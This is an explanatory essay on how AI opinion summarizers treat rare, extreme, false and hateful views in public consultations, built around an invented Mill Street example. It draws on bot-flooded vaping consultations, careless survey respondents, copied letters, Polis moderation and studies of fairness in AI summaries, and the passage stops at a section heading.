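# How an AI summarizer should treat minority, extreme or factually wrong views in group input

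## What a group summary can do with an unusual opinion

Opinion summarization condenses many people's stated views into a short text about what the group thinks. Shops use it on product reviews, governments on public consultations, and organisers of citizens' assemblies on their members' discussions. The input is a set of submissions, each of which is one person's written answer, comment or opinion as it reaches the summarizer.

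Officials have traditionally read the responses, sorted them by theme and written the report, or paid a contractor to do it. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do part of this work. The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult, a UK government tool, on a live consultation, which asked how to regulate lip fillers and other non-surgical cosmetic procedures. In the United States, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues built VoicesView for residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle (*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, 2026). It retrieves ten comments that people made on an issue at city council meetings, and a language model summarizes them, linking each claim to the comment behind it.

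A one-page summary of a thousand opinions can't include them all, so the summarizer has to decide what to do with the unusual ones, such as a worry that a dozen people raise, a demand far outside what most others want, a mistake, or an insult. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, gave a reason to think no single rule covers all of these. She defined a summary as a reduction of a source text by selecting and generalising what is important in it, then argued that importance depends on what the summary is for and that a general-purpose summary is an illusion. She had documents such as company progress reports in mind. Her argument applies even more strongly to a collection of opinions, because it has no single author who has already decided what matters, as a progress report does.

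### The Mill Street consultation

An invented example makes the choices concrete. A town asks its residents whether to close Mill Street to cars, and 200 distinct submissions arrive:

- 118 are in favour.
- 58 are against.
- 12 say that they would lose the only step-free parking.
- 8 object because they believe, wrongly, that the closure would block fire engines.
- 4 blame an ethnic group for the street's troubles, and two of these also complain of noise at night.

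A further 60 copies of one opposing text arrive as well. The council wants a page.

### Three jobs for one page

If the council wants to know what people think, the page should show which views exist and how common each one is, and give each view space in proportion. *REFER* (2025) describes a chain of prompts for this. One model classifies the opinions by frequency, another writes the summary, another compares the summary with the frequencies, and a last one revises it to fit. A report like this would give the parking objection a sentence, since 12 of 200 is 6%.

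Such a report covers only the people who wrote in. The Scottish Government's *Consultation Good Practice Guidance* illustrates this with a 2011 consultation on same-sex marriage, which drew 77,508 responses. Of those who responded, 67% opposed changing the law, but surveys of random samples of Scottish adults found 61% in favour in 2010 and 68% in 2014.

The council may instead be undecided and want to hear each argument once, however many people made it. American regulators ask for public comments in this spirit. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns commenters in its *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* that "the comment process is not a vote". The EPA, the federal environmental agency, asks for facts or perspectives it may not have considered, and adds that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. Courts have also required agencies to show that they considered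 and answered any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. By that standard, one resident who mentions the step-free parking is enough, and the other eleven add little except confidence that the problem is real. Both regulators concede, though, that public support may help guide policy, and ACUS expressly declined to say how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments.

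The two jobs conflict when people answer in their own words. The Scottish Government tells its staff not to count answers to open questions, because consultations aim to find the range of views. When it analysed responses to some draft guidance, it therefore used the open comments to identify the range of views and the closed questions to gauge their strength. The same caution applies to the parking example, where twelve people raised the issue unprompted and nobody asked the other 188 about it. Their silence is weak evidence that they don't care, so a summary can fairly say that 6% mentioned step-free parking, but not that 6% are worried about it.

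The last job is to draft a text that the group can endorse, often called a group statement. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives a procedure for a similar task. Its prompt instructs a model to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, count the labels, and settle on agreement if more than half of all the opinions agree. The model then writes a single "consensus view" that includes the substantive arguments from every valid opinion. On Mill Street, the 118 supporters exceed the threshold of 100, so the text would favour closure. If the 60 copies count as opinions, the threshold rises to 130 and the supporters fall short of it.

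The parking objection can become a condition only in a group statement. "Close the street, and keep step-free parking within reach" might win over some of the twelve and lose few of the 118. The treatment of the fire-engine objection also depends on the type of summary. In a report of opinion, it is a belief expressed in 4% of the submissions, and the council can learn from it that its leaflet was unclear. In a list of arguments, it fails as a reason against closure, though the need for emergency access remains a fair point to confirm. A group statement should leave out the false claim, but it can promise access for fire engines without taking anything away from the supporters.

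Real systems mix these jobs, sometimes within one instruction. The prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tells the model both to summarize the opinions of all participants and to respect the decision of the majority. A reader who takes the result as a report of opinion will think the town is more united than it is. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* raises a related objection, that an AI system must optimize for something, such as consensus, while democracy lets the losing side keep its standing and try again. This objection applies when a group statement is the only record. A council could instead publish the statement alongside a list of the arguments that lost.

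### Rare, extreme, false and hateful

The word "fringe" covers at least four properties of an opinion that people often treat as one, though each can occur without the others.

A *rare* view, or minority view, is one that a small share of respondents hold, whatever its merit or tone. The parking objection is rare, and it is also moderate, true and polite.

An *extreme* view is far from the centre of the group's range of positions. Suppose 70 of the 200 residents had demanded a ban on private cars everywhere in the town. Their view would be far from what the typical respondent wants, but it would not be rare, depend on a false claim or attack anyone.

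A *factually wrong* view rests on a claim that evidence shows to be false. Such views can be common and mild. When the Scottish Government consulted on a vetting scheme for people who work with vulnerable groups, many respondents believed that organisations would have to seek out certain information about people, when the proposal only required them to hand over what they already held. The respondents' worry about small charities was reasonable, given what they believed.

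A *hateful* view attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group. It may not contain a claim that can be checked. For example, "I don't want those people on our street" expresses a wish, which evidence can't refute. In a hostile enough town, this view would be common and close to the centre of local opinion.

The properties overlap in practice. The four Mill Street submissions that blame an ethnic group are rare and hateful, and if they allege something specific, they are probably false too. But a summarizer that treats one property as a sign of another will make predictable mistakes. If it filters out rare views to catch hateful ones, it will also drop the comment about parking. If it treats common views as true, it will report a widespread misunderstanding as fact. The properties also apply to individual views, and one submission can contain several. Two of the four hateful submissions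 include an ordinary complaint about noise.

### How software finds a rare view

A program that works with opinions usually starts by turning each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. *Clustering* then sorts the texts into groups of near neighbours. The common method K-means places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers a worked case. Its authors collected 1,000 opinions on how AI changes people's lives, turned each into 384 numbers, and sorted them into eight clusters. Within each cluster they looked for outliers. An outlier is a submission unlike the others around it, which may be a rare sincere view, a joke or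 an error. Their measure, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded a text's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

$$\text{outlier factor of } x = \frac{\text{average density around the } k \text{ texts nearest to } x}{\text{density around } x}$$

Here $x$ is the text, $k$ is a number the analyst picks (they used 20), and density is high where neighbouring texts are close. A value near 1 means the density around the text is similar to the density around its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means the text is more isolated than they are.

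One opinion that stood out this way came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. For a second question, about tariffs, the authors first separated the opinions by stance and then looked for outliers within each stance. One respondent welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. That reasoning was unusual regardless of how many people shared the stance, so an outlier does not have to be a minority view. The authors also took the top tenth of scores in each stance group as outliers, a rule that finds outliers in any group, however uniform.

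They also asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The people who said yes were mostly not the ones the software picked out. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets (the number of people in both, divided by the number in either) was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI. One self-described dissenter had written only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which many others had written too. Anyone who claims a summary protects "minority opinions" should therefore say which minority they mean.

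Embeddings reflect form as well as meaning. Yan and colleagues found that a short query such as "housing" tended to match comments with only a superficial connection to the topic. When they instead had a language model write an imaginary public comment on the issue and searched with its embedding, the share of retrieved comments that were relevant rose from 49.0% to 84.4%. Similarly, the embeddings of a blunt one-line objection and a long letter making the same point may be further apart than their content warrants.

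### Preserve, flag, merge or drop

A summarizer can do four things with an unusual opinion. It can *preserve* the view by reporting it as a separate point, *flag* it by adding a label or correction, *merge* it into a broader point, or *drop* it. The choice can harm the reader, the person who wrote the submission, and third parties who may not have taken part.

Preserving an unusual opinion seems the safe choice, and for the objection about step-free parking it is. But it gives the reader a longer page and perhaps a distorted sense of proportion, since a view held by 4 people gets a bullet point just as a view held by 118 does. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people mistook extreme views for majority views, and a bare list of points makes that mistake more likely. The writer is heard but may become recognisable if only one household on Mill Street fits the description. Third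 parties can gain a lot, as when somebody else's parking objection survives and helps disabled residents who never heard of the consultation. However, if the council preserves the comment blaming an ethnic group, members of that group will find it on the council's website.

Flagging suits the claim about fire engines. The Scottish Government tells analysts not to ignore comments that rest on a misunderstanding, and lets them explain the actual policy in the text or a footnote. Readers learn both what people believe and what is true, but the summary is longer and they have to trust whoever wrote the correction. The commenter's view stays on the record, with a public note that it is wrong. A mistake does more damage with flagging than with the other options, because it discredits a true objection in the council's name. Third parties still face a repeated falsehood, but with a correction attached.

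Merging is harder to see, and every summarizer does it. DSIT's *Consult*, a 2025 transparency record from the UK science and technology department, describes a tool of the same name. Its model draws topics from batches of responses, combines similar topics into a shorter list, and rewords any that express a stance into neutral terms. It then matches each response to the topics. Neutral wording makes sense when a topic has to cover both supporters and opponents. But "we would lose the only step-free parking" could easily become "parking" and be grouped with complaints from people who would rather not walk from the car park, so the reader would miss the one detail that called for action. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) tests summaries of reviews for this kind of damage, scoring them from zero to ten on whether opinions survive "without reversal,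 dilution, or flattening".

People whose submissions are merged may not recognise their own views in the result. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that most of the 144 members of the public who were shown Consult were positive about it, but many doubted that AI could catch emotional language, regional slang or sarcasm. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight. Human reviewers also disagree about themes. In a DSIT test on three questions with 200 responses each, two policy advisers matched each other's themes 62% of the time. Consult, then running on the older model GPT-4o, matched a senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while the two policy advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. A human check on the merging will catch some errors, but there is often no single right grouping to check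 against.

Dropping a view harms the reader most when the reader cannot tell that it happened. Beth Simone Noveck argued in August 2026, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. A bad merge at least leaves the word "parking", which a curious councillor could follow up, but a dropped view leaves no trace, and its writer's effort is wasted. The effect on third parties depends on the view. Dropping the ethnic blame spares the people it targets, while dropping the parking objection may leave someone unable to reach the shops. The council can also drop only part of a submission. The Scottish Government distinguishes redaction, which takes out the offensive passage and keeps the rest for analysis, from removal of the whole response. On Mill Street, redaction keeps the two complaints about noise.

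## Deciding which submissions count as opinions

Before a summarizer can preserve or drop a view, somebody has to decide whether anyone holds it. Consultations attract bots, copied letters, jokes and answers from people who didn't read the question, and some of these closely resemble rare, sincere opinions. The summary will report views that nobody holds if the filter is too loose, but a filter that is too strict may delete the submissions of the twelve Mill Street residents who need the parking.

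### The vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to end tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards and to curb vaping among children. It received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them (76%) and analysed the other 27,921, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later studied the case for the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes it as the first documented case of bots interfering on this scale with an official public health consultation.

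Of the flagged bot responses, 90,833 answered only three questions and contained no written text. Over 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to an account of the paper in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). If DHSC had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the responses it accepted, 79.6% supported them, 18% opposed them and 2.4% didn't know.

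DHSC identified the bots by how the responses arrived. The data did not fit the route a person would take when filling in the form by hand, and many responses were duplicates sent at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. This was the right kind of evidence to use, because if DHSC had removed responses for opposing the restrictions, we could have learned nothing from the 79.6%.

Outsiders can't check the result, though. DHSC refused to release all the responses, citing cost, and withheld the metadata under legal exemptions. It eventually gave Maani and Gilmore a summary table and a file of the flagged answers, which was not enough to verify the classification or show who was behind the responses. DHSC called its identification unambiguous. It is hard to believe that 90,835 people each filled in the form by hand, but real people could have sent ready-made responses with one click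 through a campaign website. Those responses would also have skipped the normal route through the form and come from a few addresses. Only the withheld data could show which happened.

The department running an Irish consultation on vaping, which closed in January 2024 with 15,821 responses, had even less evidence to work with. It had collected no identifying information, so it could not identify any response as fraudulent. *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the department took people at their word when they ticked "residents of Ireland", although a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry had publicised the consultation. Organisers therefore have to decide, before a consultation opens, what evidence to collect.

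### How careless answers create a minority

Even without bots, some people click through a survey without reading it. Their effect on the results follows from a short formula:

$$\text{observed share} = (1 - e)\,p + e\,r$$

Here $p$ is the true share of people who hold a view, $e$ is the share of respondents who answer carelessly, and $r$ is the chance that a careless respondent picks the option in question. The first term counts sincere holders of the view, and the second counts careless respondents who happened to pick it.

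Suppose nobody holds the view, so $p = 0$. If 4% of respondents answer carelessly and each of them has an even chance of ticking "yes", the observed share is $0.96 \times 0 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$. In a survey of 1,000 people, 20 would appear to hold the view.

Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives the size of the error:

$$\text{observed share} - p = e\,(r - p)$$

A level of carelessness that hardly matters for a majority view can give a small minority view more false holders than real ones. With the same $e$ and $r$, a view that 60% of people hold shows up at 59.6%. A view that 1% hold shows up at just under 3%, and about two thirds of that is noise.

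The best-known measurements of $e$ and $r$ come from Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020). Pew collected more than 60,000 interviews, at least 10,000 from each of six online sources. Some sources were opt-in panels, which people sign up for themselves, often for pay. Others recruited people from random samples of home addresses. According to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*, Pew classed 4% to 7% of the opt-in respondents as bogus because they answered untruthfully about themselves or gave illogical responses.

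These respondents also did not answer at random. Pew Research Center found that 78% of them approved of President Trump's job performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health care law he opposed. When "yes" is the approving answer, $r$ may therefore be well above one half. With $e = 7\%$ and $r = 0.84$, almost 6% of respondents would seem to support something that nobody supports.

Bogus answers may have greatly inflated one result in an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov. The poll reported in December 2023 that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. That finding was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). But a 7% share of bogus respondents could add at most 7 percentage points, even if all of them chose that answer. For the true figure to be near zero, at least a fifth of the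 young people in the poll must have answered insincerely or misread the question. Either bogus answers were far more common in that group than in opt-in polls overall, or part of the result was real. An error rate for a whole survey therefore can't simply be applied to a subgroup.

The formula also fits the vaping consultation, although there, unlike in a normal survey, someone chose $r$ on purpose. If the bots are the "careless" group, with $e = 0.765$ and $r = 0.999$, and $p$ is the 18% opposition among accepted responses, the formula gives about 81%, close to the figure that Maani and Gilmore calculated.

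Nobody has measured $e$ for a consultation like Mill Street. It is probably lower than in a paid panel, because few people write to a council about a street they don't care about. But people who respond to consultations can also be paid. The Irish government heard that a vaping firm had used financial incentives to get people to respond to a government consultation.

### Screening out jokers

Some respondents give false answers for fun. Researchers who survey teenagers have studied these "facetious" or "mischievous" responders, who tend to exaggerate their problems and falsely claim to belong to minorities. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* explains that such answers make the share of disabled, immigrant or gay pupils look implausibly high. They also make these groups seem more troubled than they are.

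The usual remedy is to look for implausible combinations of answers on unrelated topics. *Adolescents with same-sex interest* excluded pupils who reported both brushing their teeth less than once a week and suffering from at least six of eight problems with their school building, such as noise, dirt and poor chairs. This removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls in comprehensive schools, and fewer of the older students. The excluded pupils' answers were significantly associated with reporting same-sex interest ($p < 0.001$), as one would expect if jokers tick every unusual box. But pupils who really belong to a minority may also be unhappier at school and complain about more of it, and the test can't fully separate these explanations.

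Summarizers would do well to follow the method's principle of judging whether a person is sincere from something other than the opinion under study. For example, a demand to ban all private cars is not evidence that its author is joking.

Even well-designed screens remove some honest people. *Family Characteristics* treats pupils who report extremely poor hearing, sight and mobility together as facetious, though a few children do have all three. *Aspects of Gender and Sexuality*, which used a Finnish school survey, excluded the 1,449 respondents (2.0%) who gave an age below 14 or above 16, leaving 71,694. This was partly to keep the sample uniform, and the researchers accepted that a few 17-year-olds might be among the respondents for special reasons. Losing such people has little effect on an average, but it matters much more on Mill Street, where someone with several severe disabilities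 may be the person who most needs the parking.

Other checks happen during the survey. *Perceptions of Health Risks and Accessibility*, an online survey about vaping and smoking in which participants could win a $100 gift card, used two bot-detection questions. For one, participants had to type what they saw in a photo of a road sign with a number and name. The researchers accepted 864 of 1,270 responses as human. They flagged anyone who typed the number without the name, so they may have excluded some hasty people along with the bots. This check is weaker now that AI models can read road signs.

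Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compares several remedies using an opt-in survey of US adults from November 2024. Trap questions, which catch people who aren't paying attention, and an automated prescreening service each improved the data somewhat. Matching respondents to a list of registered voters did not reduce error. A match can show that a name belongs to a real voter, but that voter may not have read the questions.

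Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who said of the vaping case that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. A council that requires a photo puzzle could lose a blind resident's answer, even if there were no bots to stop.

### Why a written opinion is better evidence than a tick

A careless respondent has perhaps a 50% chance of ticking "yes" to a question about step-free parking, but almost no chance of writing "we would lose the only step-free parking" by accident. In the formula, $r$ is nearly 0 for a specific written opinion, so the second term is also nearly 0, however large $e$ is. A single resident's written comment is therefore better evidence that someone really holds the view than 2% of a large survey ticking a box, although the council can't tell from it how many others agree.

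Written answers also help to identify careless people. Pew's 2020 study included six open questions, such as which big city was nearest to where the respondent grew up. About 2% to 4% of opt-in respondents repeatedly gave answers that did not follow from the question. Fewer people typed gibberish more than once, between 0% and 1% of each sample. Pew focused on people with several mismatched answers because a single one may be an honest mistake, such as naming a state instead of a city. A consultation often gets only one answer from each person, so it has less evidence and should be slower to reject submissions.

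A vague answer is weaker evidence. Some of Pew's bogus respondents wrote as though they were taking a market research survey. An AI model that has to assign every answer to a theme could easily file a stray word of praise as support for the closure. Asking the model to mark unclear answers "unclear" avoids this, provided the summary leaves them out of the totals on both sides.

Writing takes effort, which is why the vaping bots' empty text boxes looked suspicious. But a determined troll will make that effort, and can write a convincing complaint about a disability they don't have. Requiring written answers is now also a poor defence against automation, since a language model can produce sixty different letters as easily as it can tick sixty boxes. Pew researchers warned that opt-in surveys are increasingly vulnerable to AI-driven fraud, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling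 and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Specific text still rules out carelessness, but an organiser needs evidence about the sender to rule out fraud.

Sometimes a summarizer doesn't need to decide whether a submission is sincere. If someone writes that a ramp at the north end of Mill Street is the only step-free route to the pharmacy, the council can go and check, and the ramp matters whether or not the writer was sincere.

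### Reading the "other" pile

Analysts usually sort written answers by theme, which survey researchers call coding, and put answers that fit no theme under "other". This category mixes rare sincere views with jokes and misplaced answers, so a filter that discards it also discards the sincere views.

The vaping consultation had 27 open questions. For answers from individuals, DHSC used software to group similar responses by their characteristic words. At least two officials then chose a theme for each group after looking at its words and sample quotes. They coded the answers from organisations by hand. The UK government report mostly lists "main themes", which suits readers who want the overall picture, but an argument that only one person made is unlikely to appear.

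Closed questions raise a related problem. *How a "Something Else" Response Option for Sexual Identity Affects National Survey* describes how many older US surveys asked about sexual identity with a short list of answers. People who fitted none of them had to pick one anyway or skip the question. Adding "something else" gives these people an answer they can choose, but it combines different identities into one category, so we mainly learn that the list was too short.

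Suppose three Mill Street answers had ended up under "other": a proposal to turn the street into a canal, a complaint about bin collections, and a question about how hearses would reach the chapel. Reporting them only as "Other: 3" would hide the hearse question, the only one the council needs to act on. It is better for someone to read all the "other" answers, which are usually few, and give each relevant point its own line before discarding anything. An AI summarizer can help by listing these answers word for word instead of summarizing them.

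### How Polis filters statements

Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions, handles the problem differently by having participants judge one another's statements. Taiwan's government has used it often. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes the process. An organiser sets a topic, and participants submit statements of up to 140 characters. Others can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a map that places people who vote alike close together, and sorts them into opinion groups. Finally, it picks out the statements with the most agreement in each group and labels them consensus comments.

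The grouping depends only on votes. A blunt sentence and a polished one with the same votes get the same treatment, which avoids the problem embeddings have with differences in style. The drawback is that the grouping ignores content. Connor reports that the leader of a Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one experiment because he saw no substantive connection between the statements it presented as consensus.

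Organisers can filter statements before or after people see them. *Moderation*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes two modes. In strict mode, the default, nobody sees a statement until the organiser approves it. In permissive mode, every statement appears at once, and the organiser can remove it later. The guide recommends strict mode when Polis is embedded in an organiser's own website, since participants could otherwise post profanity there. Under strict mode, a rare view also has to wait for a moderator, and fewer people will vote on it if approval comes late.

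The main reason to filter is to save attention. Participants vote 20 to 60 times on average, while a conversation with thousands of people can have 1,000 statements or more. A typical participant in one of these therefore sees 2% to 6% of the statements, and each "lol whatever" uses up votes that a real proposal could have had. (False and hateful statements are a harder case, because their authors may be sincere.)

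Under the guidance, organisers should also reject duplicates but keep statements that differ subtly in meaning. These can be hard to tell apart. In the guidance's example, organisers should reject "Traffic management has been really bad" if "We need better traffic management" is already in. But a resident could agree with the complaint and still think that a fix would cost too much. Wrongly rejecting a statement as a duplicate does limited harm in Polis, since anyone who shares the view can vote for the statement that remains. Written consultations have no such votes, so deleting a duplicate may remove the only record that a second person agreed.

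Statements with two ideas cause a different problem, because someone who votes "disagree" might object to either one. The guidance's example is a comment that proposes both treating opioids as a health emergency and imprisoning doctors who overprescribe. The organiser should reject such a comment and resubmit it as two. Splitting works when the ideas are independent, but splitting "close the street only if the step-free parking stays" turns a conditional supporter into an unconditional one. A summarizer that breaks submissions into single points therefore needs to keep each condition with the proposal it limits.

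Participants don't learn whether a moderator rejected their statement. To make up for this, the guidance recommends telling people in advance that the full data will be public, then releasing all of it, including every statement and a record of which ones the moderators removed. Anyone can then check whether the organiser was removing spam or dissent. Maani and Gilmore had no comparable record for the vaping consultation.

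### The sixty copies on Mill Street

The Mill Street council has received 60 copies of one opposing text. If it counts each copy as a person, the 58 plain opponents become 118, equal to the number of supporters. Adding the 8 people who object because of fire engines would put the opponents ahead. If the council wants a list of arguments, the copies add one argument at most, and none if someone else has already made it. If bots sent the copies, they should be left out.

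Identical wording shows that somebody organised the responses, but it doesn't settle which of these is right, because real people often sign letters that someone else wrote. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that, in a consultation on vaping reforms, 26% of submissions from individual e-cigarette users contained text from a template that an industry-led campaign had supplied. Those users may well have agreed with every word. Copies can also make up nearly the whole input. When the UK consulted on plain packaging for tobacco, all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. In a case like that, the main finding of the summary depends on how the summarizer counts copies.

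The council should look for evidence that 60 different people chose to send the text:

- **Replies.** It can write to the senders and ask them to confirm. If it contacts a random 20 and 15 confirm, about 45 of the copies probably have a person behind them. The true number may be higher, since people ignore emails from councils.
- **Arrival.** Sixty copies within a minute from one connection suggest a script or a campaign's server. A shared connection alone proves little, because residents of a care home or users of a library may all have the same one.
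- **Additions.** A sender who adds "my bakery gets its flour delivered at six" has made a new point, and that sentence deserves the same treatment as any other submission.

If most senders confirm, a report of opinion should count them as people. It should say that 60 people sent the same letter, and name the organiser if the council knows who it is. There is a precedent for this kind of label in the vaping consultation, where DHSC required respondents to disclose links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The consultation report summarized their views separately, but the government did not consider them when it set policy. A summary can likewise describe a campaign and let the council decide how much weight to give it.

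If the evidence remains unclear, the council should publish the count of distinct submissions (118 for and 58 against) separately from the 60 copies of an opposing letter that it could not trace to individuals. A single total would not show whether the council had included the copies.

Automatically removing similar texts can remove genuine opinions. An organiser worried about AI-written variants might delete every submission whose embedding lies close to another's. But the twelve residents who wrote about step-free parking also sent similar texts, because they have the same problem, and the filter would reduce their submissions to one. This would do little harm in a list of arguments, but in a report of opinion it would shrink a 6% minority to half a percent. Similar wording is a reason to check the senders, and the council should delete a submission only if the check finds evidence of fraud.

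## Why rare opinions drop out of AI summaries

Suppose the Mill Street council has dealt with the copied letters, and all 200 distinct submissions reach a language model. The parking objection can still disappear, even if the model has no bias against rare views. Let $s$ be the chance that any one submission leaves a recognisable trace in the summary. If $m$ people make the same point, and their chances are independent, then

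$$\text{chance that the point survives} = 1 - (1 - s)^m$$

With $s = 0.1$, a point that 118 people make is almost certain to survive, one that 12 people make survives 72% of the time, and one that a single person makes survives 10% of the time. Real summarizers probably drop rare points more often than this, because they tend to favour whatever the input repeats.

### Arguments that match no group

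Many systems sort opinions before summarizing them. One method, key point analysis, first produces a short list of key points, general arguments such as "the street would be safer for children". It then scores how well each submission matches each key point, so that the summary can report how many people made each point. A submission that matches no key point does not appear in the summary. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that one system from 2023 discarded such submissions.

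Researchers may not notice this loss, because ArgKP, the standard test data for key point analysis, contains few rare arguments. Its makers removed key points that few arguments matched. They also had an expert debater write the key points without seeing the arguments, so an objection the expert didn't foresee would have had no key point to match. A system can therefore do well on ArgKP and still leave out a rare point like the step-free parking.

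Van der Meer and colleagues added two other collections, one from debate websites and one from a consultation on COVID-19 policy. They ranked the key points by how many arguments belonged to each, tested the matching on the rarest points, and gradually added more common ones. ChatGPT was worse at matching rare points in all three collections. A smaller program trained to recognise matching arguments did almost as well on rare points as on common ones in the debate-website data, so the loss is avoidable. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, and a current model would probably match far better, but that doesn't help if the system still discards whatever is left over.

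To see whether the rare arguments contain anything new, the researchers measured what share of the noun phrases under the less common key points never appeared under the more common ones. The share was 17% in ArgKP, 40% in the debate-website data and 64% in the consultation. I would put little weight on the last figure, since the consultation data had only about 200 arguments, and small sets of text share few phrases even when they discuss the same things. In that data, 79% of the phrases under the common key points were missing from the rare ones. New words also don't always mean new ideas. Still, the low figure for ArgKP is what you'd expect, because its makers had already filtered out the rarest arguments.

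### Compression favours a few sources

A shorter summary has less room for unusual points. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this problem with large language models. It tested nine models on tweets, reviews, court arguments and debates. The study divided each input by who wrote it (for example, by political party or star rating) and counted a summary as unfair if any group got less than 80% of its proportional share. About three quarters of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair by this measure.

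This test is strict when there are many groups. If ten speakers each supply a tenth of a debate, each must get at least 8% of the summary, and if even one falls short, the whole summary counts as unfair. Unsurprisingly, nearly every summary of the court arguments failed. When the researchers credited each word of a summary to the groups that had used it, 95% of the human-written Amazon summaries were unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's, although the two were about level on another measure. GPT-3.5 did worst with one-sentence summaries and best with three-sentence ones. Adding a definition of fairness to its prompt cut the unfair share only from 51% to 47% on tweets about an allergy drug.

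Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, studied which parts of the input reach the summary. They used about 900 controversies covered by The Flip Side, a publication that sets left-wing and right-wing commentary side by side. Each came with around ten passages, and eleven models summarized each side's view in one sentence. The models often took specific claims from a few passages instead of combining all the passages. For example, the publication's editors wrote that the right applauded Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, but three models led with the argument that Republicans had broken no norms, which they took from the same few passages.

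Compression can also exaggerate a rare view. If the model builds its sentence around one unusual submission, a reader will mistake that argument for the typical one. The council could check for this by summarizing the submissions several times, in a different order each time, and comparing the results. A person should review any point that appears in only some of the summaries.

### Brief, hesitant and heated wording

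When two residents hold the same view, the one who writes a letter can have a better chance of influencing the summary than the one who writes a single word. Deas and McKeown found that longer passages contributed somewhat more of their distinctive words to the summary, but a passage's position in the input had a larger effect.

The models drew less on passages with very few or very many emotionally charged words, though the researchers had also expected them to draw more on emotional language. The human editors did the same, to a lesser extent. The researchers suggest that such passages may express views unlike the others, so the cause would be content rather than tone. They can't tell from their data which is the cause, because nobody rewrote the same opinion in a calmer or angrier voice and ran the summary again. A council could easily do that with a dozen of its own submissions.

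Summarizers may also overlook people because they write hesitantly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study behind the kombucha and tariff examples, suggests this explanation after finding that people who thought they disagreed with most Americans often wrote with little confidence. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only a handful of examples. One of these people wrote that AI offered a judgement-free space to talk about PTSD. Many others had mentioned AI as a source of support, and a summary could easily cover them all with "some people use AI for emotional support", which would leave out why the support mattered to this person.

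### DeliberationBank

The same study provides the most direct measurement of how well summaries represent unusual opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, began with 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions asked people to take a side on issues such as tariffs, refugees or public health insurance. The other five were open-ended and asked, for example, how AI had changed their lives or what they thought of tipping.

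Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The researchers then recruited 4,500 new people, six for each summary. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- representativeness, or how well it reflected the rater's own perspective
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or whether the rater would want policymakers to use it

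Each person also compared the summary with another one on the same four qualities.

The researchers used 3,600 of these 4,500 sets of ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that predicts the four scores from a question, one person's opinion and a summary. They kept the other 900 to test it. They needed an automatic judge because the next step required roughly 700,000 judgments. In that step, 18 models summarized between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, three times over, and the judge scored every summary against every opinion in its input. Most general-purpose models took eight seconds or more per judgment, and at eight seconds each, one model would need about two months to make them all in sequence. DeliberationJudge takes about 0.03 seconds per judgment, or about six hours in all.

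On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall scores ranged only from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini. They rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off.

### The minority study

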